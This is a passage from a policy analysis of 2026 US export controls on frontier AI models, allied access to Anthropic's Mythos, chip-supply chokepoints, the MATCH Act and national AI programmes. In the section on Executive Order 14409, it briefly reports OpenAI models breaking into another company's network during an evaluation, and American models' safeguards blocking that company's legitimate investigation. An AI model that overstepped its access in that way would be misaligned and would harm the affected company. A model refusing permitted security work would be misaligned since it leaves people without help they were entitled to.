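Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, citing progress in daily talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), and Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

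For the next four days, the exception for Mythos 5 covered foreigners who worked for trusted American employers, but not allied organisations themselves. A French engineer at a listed American bank could use the model, but a bank in Paris could not. Fable 5 remained off for everybody.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a small group of partners. It said it did this at the government's request and had shared the partners' identities with officials. Semafor called the partners "government-approved", a stronger description than OpenAI's own. OpenAI presented the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks. Because GPT-5.6 was new, no foreign government lost existing access, but allied customers had to wait for an American decision before they could use it.

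Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company had also promised to work with the government on standards for future releases. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) points out that Commerce can restrict access again.

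### What allies asked for

The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, three days after the order. Leaders and officials raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story based on diplomatic sources, says the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official replied only that the president's team had "an open line of communication" with allies. Ten days later, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" to refer to American organisations.

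The EU had wanted access to Mythos since before the order. European officials had visited San Francisco in late May to discuss joining Project Glasswing, and after the order the Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. On 25 June, with both models still unavailable to Europeans, it signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 1 July that the EU looked forward to more intensive talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. His statement suggests that the Commission was not satisfied with ENISA's reported place in Glasswing.

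European officials were also in the United States to arrange a technology dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said EU law was "not up for negotiation" in the dialogue. Brussels had a substitute model and a forum for further requests, but no guarantee against another sudden order.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. In a preview titled *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official programme to barely mention the subject while allies pressed for access on the sidelines. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that the alliance had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. The Financial Times' list of countries with Mythos includes NATO but not Estonia. NATO's ability to scan its own systems does not help members scan their national ones. No agreement on model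 access from the summit is publicly known.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should help design the controls, so that they apply similar standards rather than have rules imposed on them. Unlike the G7 proposal, which covers only access, this would give allies some warning and perhaps a say. It would also require more of Washington, because American officials would have to consult others before using a power they had just used without even an interagency review.

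Allied pressure may have helped to end the cut-off, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Lutnick justified the first relaxation by citing progress with Anthropic, and the full reversal followed the company's security commitments. Countries regained access at the same time whether or not they had signed any of the pacts, as one would expect if Commerce was settling a dispute with a company.

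### Whether pact membership predicted access

The fairest date for comparing Pax Silica membership with access to Mythos is 2 June, when Anthropic had just expanded Project Glasswing and Lutnick had not yet intervened. Pax Silica had 14 signatories, including the United States. Fifteen foreign countries had access to Mythos, counting the Financial Times' 14 and Britain, which already had access through its AI Security Institute.

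| | Reported to have Mythos | Not reported to have Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Pax Silica by 2 June | Australia, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Sweden | Finland, Israel, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, UAE |
| Had not signed by 2 June | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Switzerland | All other countries |

The 15 countries with access to the strongest models were six of Pax Silica's 13 foreign signatories and nine countries that had not signed. Singapore and Israel, both founders, were missing from the reported list. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands got access before they joined.

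Pax Silica signatories still did much better than the world as a whole, partly because Washington invited rich countries with technology industries. Comparing only the 18 countries in the top tier of the 2025 chip rule helps to correct for this, since Washington trusted all of them with advanced chips but only some had signed Pax Silica.

| Group on 2 June | Countries | Reported to have Mythos |
|---|---|---|
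| Top chip tier, signed Pax Silica | 7 | 5 |
| Top chip tier, had not signed | 11 | 8 |
| Outside the top tier, signed Pax Silica | 6 | 1 |
| Five Eyes, without the US | 4 | 4 |

Membership in the old top chip tier predicted access to Mythos far better than signing Pax Silica did. Of the 15 countries with access, all but India and Switzerland had been in that tier. Within the tier, 71% of Pax Silica signatories and 73% of non-signatories had access. Outside it, India was the only one of six signatories with access.

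All four of America's Five Eyes partners had access to Mythos, including Australia and Britain, the two that also belong to AUKUS. Intelligence ties may have helped, but the four were also in the top chip tier, and 11 countries outside the partnership had access too. NATO membership was a poor predictor of access, as only nine of America's 31 NATO allies had it.

The country list comes from one anonymous source. The Financial News' *Anthropic says Mythos will be deployed in 15 countries* (2026), a Korean report, repeats the Financial Times' list, so it is not independent confirmation. The list may also be missing countries, and it is short enough that adding one would change the proportions. Anthropic chose organisations rather than countries, and its test of how many people an attack could affect favours countries with large banks, chipmakers and network operators. Finland or Norway could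 have been acceptable to Washington and still have had few companies that met the test.

The 12 June order exempted no ally. Australia and Britain, which belong to every pact, lost Fable 5 at the same time as Switzerland, which belongs to none. Pax Silica's promise to try to provide access gave its members no priority when Lutnick drew up the list of exceptions on 26 June.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

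President Trump had signed an order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before Commerce used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of Executive Order 14409. It tells security agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

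- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
- It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the selective release, and the public may have to wait longer. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. Commerce's order to Anthropic was legally compatible with this because it rested on separate export-control powers, but developers could now see what might happen if they declined to cooperate.

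The order does not define a trusted partner or mention allied governments. Its stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A foreign power company might qualify, but the order gives it no right to request access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. An American review is therefore an uncertain substitute for a middle power's own testing.

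The framework was due by 1 August. On 3 August the five senators, all Democrats, asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority and a way for companies to appeal. They also asked how it would avoid cutting off allied users who posed no threat. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models, and said that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the 12 June order. A share price reflects what investors expect, so this is weak evidence that governments or companies switched. The senators also gave a more concrete example from July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during an evaluation. That company investigated with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models blocked too much of the work.

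By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare commentary *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to countries that want to test models themselves. Britain's institute, the only foreign body with access to Mythos in April, has since lost early access. In November The Information reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Foreign governments therefore cannot know whether they could become trusted partners or what conditions they would have to meet.

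Developers can also withhold models without an order from Washington. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the measures, which also included delaying training of the next model by at least six weeks. The pause covers only new models, so foreign customers can keep using those already on sale. It also applies to American customers, so it is more even-handed than the exceptions of 26 June. While the pause lasts, a middle power that wants Anthropic's newest model will have to get it through a selective programme like Glasswing, if the company offers one. Anthropic's security checks may then matter as much as that country's relations with Washington.

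## Control of chip equipment, memory and materials

American companies design the leading AI chips but depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to make them. Each of these countries holds a chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few companies that buyers cannot quickly replace them. The four governments could in principle threaten to withhold supplies unless they get access to frontier models or a say in how developers test them. None is publicly known to have done so. They have mostly used their position to protect their trade, and Washington has often pressed them to use it against China.

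### Who controls which stage

Printing the finest circuits onto silicon wafers takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Before printing, another machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Japanese companies lead in both the chemical and the coating machines. The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it so that data reaches it quickly.

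The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025, apart from ASML's monopoly, which is unchanged. The HBM figure is based on data from Counterpoint Research and the foundry figure on data from TrendForce, both market research firms. The replacement times are rough judgements based on the cases described after the table.

| Stage | Main holder | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Ten years or more |
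| Advanced photoresists | Several Japanese companies | About 90% | A few years, faster for some chemicals |
| Resist-coating machines | Tokyo Electron, Japan | About 90% | Several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Just under 80% | Two to four years |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, Taiwan | About 70%, and more for the most advanced chips | Four to five years per factory |

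ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers only began mass production with them around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese state-backed project had built a prototype EUV machine and aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, sees no threat from Chinese lithography companies and thinks they have made little progress. He was speaking while investors were assessing ASML's results, so he had a reason to sound confident.

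Taiwan's lead is easier to copy because TSMC is building factories abroad. It announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, but it introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, planned to start production in 2027 at a new factory in Idaho.

Materials can be easier to replace than their suppliers' market shares suggest. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chipmakers kept working by using their stocks, buying photoresist from a plant in Belgium and developing local supplies of hydrogen fluoride. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new government in Seoul offered to settle the dispute. By then Korean companies had found ways to buy less from Japan, so the main lasting effect of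 the restrictions was to reduce Japan's leverage.

### What a cut-off would cost each side

Under Drezner's comparison, a threat to withhold supplies can work only if the United States would lose more from the cut-off than from conceding, and if the supplier can bear its own losses, including any from retaliation. ASML and the Korean memory makers both have large amounts at stake.

ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth, which leaves roughly €35 billion from everyone else. If the Dutch government blocked shipments of new machines to factories in the United States alone, it would delay Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants. ASML could probably sell the machines to other customers, since some are already discussing purchases for 2029 and 2030. But the ban would have little effect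 on American AI companies, whose processors come mainly from Taiwan.

To hurt American companies such as Nvidia, the Dutch would have to stop ASML's exports to Taiwan and South Korea too, and ASML would then lose most of its €35 billion in revenue. Factories would keep using the machines they already have, so the United States would at first lose only growth in its chip supply. Nvidia earned about $190 billion from data centres in the year to January 2026. A shortage would have to remove about a fifth of that before Nvidia lost as much revenue as ASML, which could take a year or more. The Dutch would also have started an unprovoked trade war with Taiwan and South Korea.

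A halt to servicing would work faster, because the machines need regular maintenance, parts and software updates. ASML's servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €13 billion a year at that rate. American lawmakers want to use this threat against China.

South Korea could do more damage in less time. Its two HBM makers sell just under 80% of the world's supply, and an AI processor is of little use without this memory. If they stopped supplying the Taiwanese plants that assemble Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia could not find other memory, Nvidia would lose up to about $150 billion in annual revenue once its stocks ran out. Bank of America forecast a world HBM market of about $55 billion for 2026, which puts the Korean share at about $43 billion. Nvidia would lose more than three times as much revenue as the Korean companies, before counting the effect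 on cloud companies and AI developers.

| | ASML stops new machines | ASML stops servicing | Korea stops HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | US, Taiwan, South Korea | US, Taiwan, South Korea | US chip designers |
| Supplier's lost sales per year | Most of €35 billion | Most of €13 billion | About $43 billion |
| When American AI would suffer | After a year or more | Within weeks or months | Within months |
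| Main American retaliation | Withholding parts for ASML's machines | The same | Tariffs, limits on Korean factories in China |

These are upper limits, and they leave out how Washington would respond. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines at a subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could stop it from building more machines. That could end ASML's EUV sales to every customer, and the loss could outlast the Dutch restrictions. Washington would be reluctant to do this because it would also deprive American chipmakers of machines, but a small country would have to take the risk seriously.

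South Korea is exposed to American pressure in other ways. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory in China with American equipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department replaced their standing permission to bring in this equipment with yearly licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned in January 2026 that memory companies would have to build in the United States or face a 100% tariff. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence. It passes the first test more easily than the Netherlands, but probably fails the second unless the dispute threatens something as important as the alliance.

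### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage supports the claim that nobody can replace the Korean companies quickly, because sharply higher prices did not bring in a new supplier within the year. AI data centres have bought so much memory that phone and computer makers cannot get enough. IDC, a market research firm, estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026.

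The shortage made the Korean companies richer, but there is little sign that it gave the Korean government more influence over AI. The June cut-off of Anthropic's strongest models came during the shortage and applied to South Korea too. Seoul did not publicly threaten to hold back memory, so the episode shows only that holding a chokepoint did not by itself deter Washington. The biggest buyers had also signed long-term contracts, and a government that wanted to redirect the supply would have to make its own companies break them.

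### Controls adopted at American request

The Netherlands and Japan have used their control of equipment mainly against China, at Washington's urging. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. In January 2023 the two countries reached an understanding with the United States on wider controls. Japan's rules, covering 23 types of chipmaking equipment, took effect that July, and Dutch licence requirements for ASML's more advanced DUV machines followed in September. A few days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

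The controls slowed China less than their supporters hoped. Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026 on the DUV machines they could still buy, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 DUV machines are now thought to be running in China. By exposing each wafer several times, Chinese engineers have made advanced chips on this older equipment, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, though at higher cost and with more waste.

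Cooperation brought the Dutch and Japanese governments some relief from American law. In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over some older ASML machines with any American content, and in September 2024 the Dutch took over the licensing of those machines. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries were also in the top tier of the 2025 chip rule. Their cooperation may have helped them qualify, though Ireland and Finland were also in the top tier without a comparable equipment industry.

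Another case suggests that suppliers can use chips for narrow diplomatic purposes without gaining much. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded the status of Taiwan's representative office there, but suspended them within days. South Africa was the weaker side in that dispute. Using the same tactic against the United States would be much more dangerous for Taiwan because it depends on American arms.

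### The Nexperia dispute

Wingtech, a Chinese company that the US had put on a trade blacklist, owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips for cars and electronics. In June 2025, according to court documents, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to go if the company was to get an exemption. On 29 September, Washington extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. The next day, the Dutch government invoked a Cold War law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him in October.

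China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finished about 70% of its products. The chips cost very little, but carmakers must test and approve any replacement before installing it. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China began allowing exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. The company's Dutch and Chinese sides were still in conflict in early 2026.

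The Netherlands had legal authority over the company's headquarters, but China had the factories that finished the chips, and the Dutch could not replace them within weeks. The dispute also helps explain why the Dutch government is wary of further controls on ASML's trade with China. Seven weeks of pressure over cheap components made the government back down, and a dispute over ASML could bring retaliation against much more important supplies.

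### The MATCH Act and the Dutch talks

American lawmakers have proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment suppliers a deadline to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they missed it, the US would extend its own controls to their machines. The original bill would have banned sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chipmakers as restricted companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

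The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), put before a House committee in April, would extend American controls to foreign machines with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, and to machines containing chips that American technology presumably helped to design or make. Almost any modern machine contains such chips, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American parts. Allies would have 240 days to act, with a possible 60-day extension, and servicing machines at the listed Chinese factories would require a licence. The Commerce Department could lift its controls on a country that adopted equivalent ones, and the law would expire after five years.

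The latest version reportedly gives allies 150 days. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright. The change brings the servicing rules closer to the April text and would leave ASML's service contracts dependent on American officials.

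Losing China would be costly but bearable for ASML. IO+ gives the usual estimate as $1–1.5 billion for lost servicing, and up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese sales. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ASML also has plenty of other customers at present. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that demand has outpaced the company's plans to raise production capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028.

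Drezner's comparison of a threat with a concession helps explain the Dutch position. Suppose Washington threatened to cut off the American parts ASML needs unless the company gave up about €9 billion of sales to China. A cut-off would put all €44–45 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Counting only sales, the Dutch should concede if they think the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. Under JPMorgan's smaller estimate of ASML's loss from conceding, the threshold falls to about 10%.

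Under the MATCH Act, ASML would lose the Chinese business that the act restricts whether the Dutch government complied or Washington imposed the controls itself. Complying would at least let the Dutch government keep control of licensing, but Beijing would then hold it responsible. IO+ notes that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch can also hope that Washington won't enforce the law fully. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) points out that the White House would have discretion over enforcement and that President Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi.

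Supporters of the bill argue that the Dutch are protecting a market that will disappear anyway. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, expects Beijing to use the machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out. FDD Action, an advocacy group that has endorsed the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. Critics reply that an end to servicing could encourage Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them. The 2023 controls left out most DUV machines and let China buy hundreds of them, which partly supports Moolenaar's argument but is not direct evidence of what an end to servicing would do.

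The Dutch government has fought the bill mainly through lobbying. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington the same week he lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In September the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was confident of a compromise (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*). According to Reiners, the bill had seemed unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters. By late November Sjoerdsma was telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

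The Dutch have also looked for support elsewhere in Europe. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, offered closer coordination through dialogue "on an equal footing" and did not threaten to withhold anything. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had described the bill as an initiative of Congress, so the Europeans have no obvious person to bargain with.

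Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the act was too broad and might slip into 2027 if lawmakers could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Dutch lobbying may have contributed to the softer servicing rules and the possible delay, but American senators had their own objections.

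### Bargains for AI access or safety

Middle powers have traded some of their position in the chip industry for better tariff terms. Taiwan agreed in January 2026 that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. In 2025, South Korea had promised $350 billion in investment, and its tariff deal included assurances on chips. Both governments mainly offered Washington money and factories. Factories in America reduce US dependence on chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, so the deals used up part of the leverage that the two governments might have wanted later.

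Companies came closest to trading chip supplies for AI access. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. OpenAI also agreed to explore building data centres in South Korea with Korean partners. The Korean president attended the announcement, but the deal was mostly a large purchase and did not guarantee that Korea could keep using OpenAI's models if the US government ordered a cut-off. Samsung and SK Hynix later got access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, but Anthropic chose the project's members on security grounds.

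No middle power is publicly known to have traded chips, equipment or materials for a commitment on AI safety. Astralis Foundation and a partner offered about $10 million in 2026 for projects on middle powers, including ways of using leverage to make AI safer. Their call for proposals lists three achievements, none of which relied on withholding supplies: the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI Safety Institute and a research agenda that Singapore convened.

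Timing is the most likely reason for the lack of access deals. Until April 2026, foreign customers could buy access to most of the strongest American models, so their governments did not need to bargain for it. The June cut-off then lasted 18 days, which was too short to change export rules and carry out a credible threat. Governments also had more immediate uses for their bargaining power, such as lowering tariffs and protecting sales to China.

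A safety commitment is also harder to obtain because the US government would have to impose it on its own companies. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence on security grounds, but it would be bargaining with the US Commerce Department, which does not decide how OpenAI or Anthropic test their models. President Trump's June order on frontier models also disclaimed any compulsory licensing. South Korea has a more direct route because AI developers need memory, whereas they don't buy lithography machines. But Seoul would have to persuade Samsung and SK Hynix to put safety conditions into contracts with some of their best customers.

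Some bargains may also be secret. Governments rarely publish threats to allies, and if an official raised memory supplies in a private conversation about model access, there would be no public record. The public evidence that no formal exchange took place is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether a supplier's position ever influenced an American decision.

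## Domestic compute, national models and researchers

Middle powers can also reduce their need to bargain by building AI at home, and many have paid to do so. Officials often call this "sovereign AI", a term that covers three separate aims.

The cheapest option is to run AI services at home, so that a hospital or tax office can keep using them if a foreign supplier cuts off access. This takes a model the government can keep and enough chips to run it. Training a competitive model costs much more, and a country has to keep paying because the best models keep improving. A few governments hope instead for a specialised facility that foreigners need. Belgium has imec, a chipmaking research centre where Intel, Samsung and TSMC work on new production methods. Such a facility can give a country leverage, whereas home services and national models mostly reduce the harm from a cut-off, which is *L*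 in Drezner's comparison.

### Six programmes compared

The table gives the EU's two stages on separate rows.

| Programme | Main aim | Public money | Chips | Best open model on the index (frontier: 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Computing for researchers and start-ups | €1.5 billion for the first seven sites | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s at the largest, JUPITER in Germany | No joint model |
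| EU gigafactories | Training and running very large models | Up to €10 billion | None yet | None yet |
| South Korea's competition | A competitive national model | About $350 million | About 1,000 B200s for each remaining team | 47 |
| Switzerland's Apertus | An open model for public use | Research grants and time on a public supercomputer | 10,752 GH200s in the Alps supercomputer, shared with other research | Below 47 |
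| Canada's compute strategy | Computing for companies and universities | C$2 billion over five years | Hundreds of H100s at each of several university sites | Below 47 |
| UAE | Large data centres, plus national models | Paid for by state-backed companies | Up to 35,000 GB300s licensed for G42 | Below 47 |
| UK's Isambard-AI | Research and safety work | £225 million | 5,448 GH200s | No national model |

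The last column uses version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding and science. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists the top score in August 2026 as 63, for Anthropic's Claude Opus. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis by Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes South Korea's Motif 3 as the best open model from outside China. Motif 3 scored 47, so the open models of Switzerland, Canada and the UAE must have scored lower.

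A GH200 does roughly as much AI work as an H100, so JUPITER has about 0.14% of the world's AI computing power and Isambard-AI about 0.03%. The chips licensed for G42 have as much processing power as about 132,000 H100s, more than five times as much as JUPITER. Britain uses Isambard-AI mainly for science and AI safety research, where a few thousand chips can do a lot, but it would be small for training a frontier model.

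Canada's strategy offers up to C$700 million towards private data centres, up to C$1 billion for public computing, including a new supercomputer, and up to C$300 million to help companies pay for computing time. The best-known grant, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto developer that has since agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The grant may keep a Canadian company competitive, but it does not give hospitals or ministries computing power of their own.

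Of the six, the UAE comes closest to having a facility that foreigners need. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt of the campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies would use most of the chips there. If they came to rely on the site, Washington would have a reason not to cut the UAE off. South Korea could reach a similar position. In July 2026 its companies announced $919 billion of investment to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and a total of 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of that capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. But a country that interfered with the foreign companies using its data centres would probably lose its next shipment of chips.

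The EU's gigafactories are still at the planning stage. In July 2026, EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers, opened the tender for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Each site must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful existing AI factory. If the comparison is with JUPITER, the minimum is 72,000 to 96,000 chips.

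In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the two sets of bids to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budgets and commit money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Winners will have 18 months from signing to start operating (eWeek, *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*), so the sites in that set are unlikely to open before late 2028.

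### South Korea's competition

South Korea set the clearest target, a home-grown model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Its science ministry launched a competition to build one in June 2025. The ministry chose five groups, lent chips to those that needed them, shared data among them all, and planned to eliminate one group about every six months. In the first round, the judges also disqualified Naver, the country's main search company, because although it had trained its own language model, the parts that processed images and sound came from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

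Four companies submitted new models in the summer of 2026. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, reported these results:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Index score | Second-round result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 47 | Eliminated |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | Advanced |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | Advanced |
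| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | Advanced |

Money Today calculated that South Korea's 95% target required more than 57 points. No South Korean model met it, and even Motif fell ten points short. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone could download, scored 60 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*.

The government then eliminated Motif, the only team that had come close to the capability target. The index counted for 25 of the 100 marks, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four, and Motif came last in the user tests. Kan and colleagues find the decision baffling, pointing out that the testers knew which company had made each model and that the experts marked vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said only slight differences separated the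 teams. Both sides have a point, because the ministry had set a target for capability but gave much of the credit for practical use. A country that mainly wants dependable services could reasonably prefer SK Telecom's model, which the company was already supplying for defence work.

Motif's result is still the best evidence that a middle power can train a respectable model cheaply. The company has fewer than 30 employees and 768 B200 chips, and Kan and colleagues put the computing cost of Motif 3 at about $15 million, including experiments. The small-order limit in the 2025 chip rule would have let a single university import nearly as many chips every year as Motif has. Kan and colleagues also warn that Motif may have to leave South Korea to find money and computing power.

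In October the government announced a second programme with ten times the budget. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and companies must match the sum. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes the goal as competing with the leading Chinese open models, a more modest aim than matching American ones. The chip budget is about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and running costs.

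The original competition will continue, with a new emphasis on industrial uses. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two tracks can coexist, because companies and ministries would use the better model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal more clearly, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

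The June cut-off gave the government another reason to spend. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, links Seoul's hurry to fears of losing access to the foreign models that help protect critical infrastructure. A model used for that purpose must be good at finding software vulnerabilities, which a high score on general benchmarks does not guarantee.

### Apertus and the uses of a weaker model

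In Switzerland, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. Unlike nearly all open-weight models, it comes with its training data and code as well as its parameters. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). The three institutions announced version 1.5 in July 2026.

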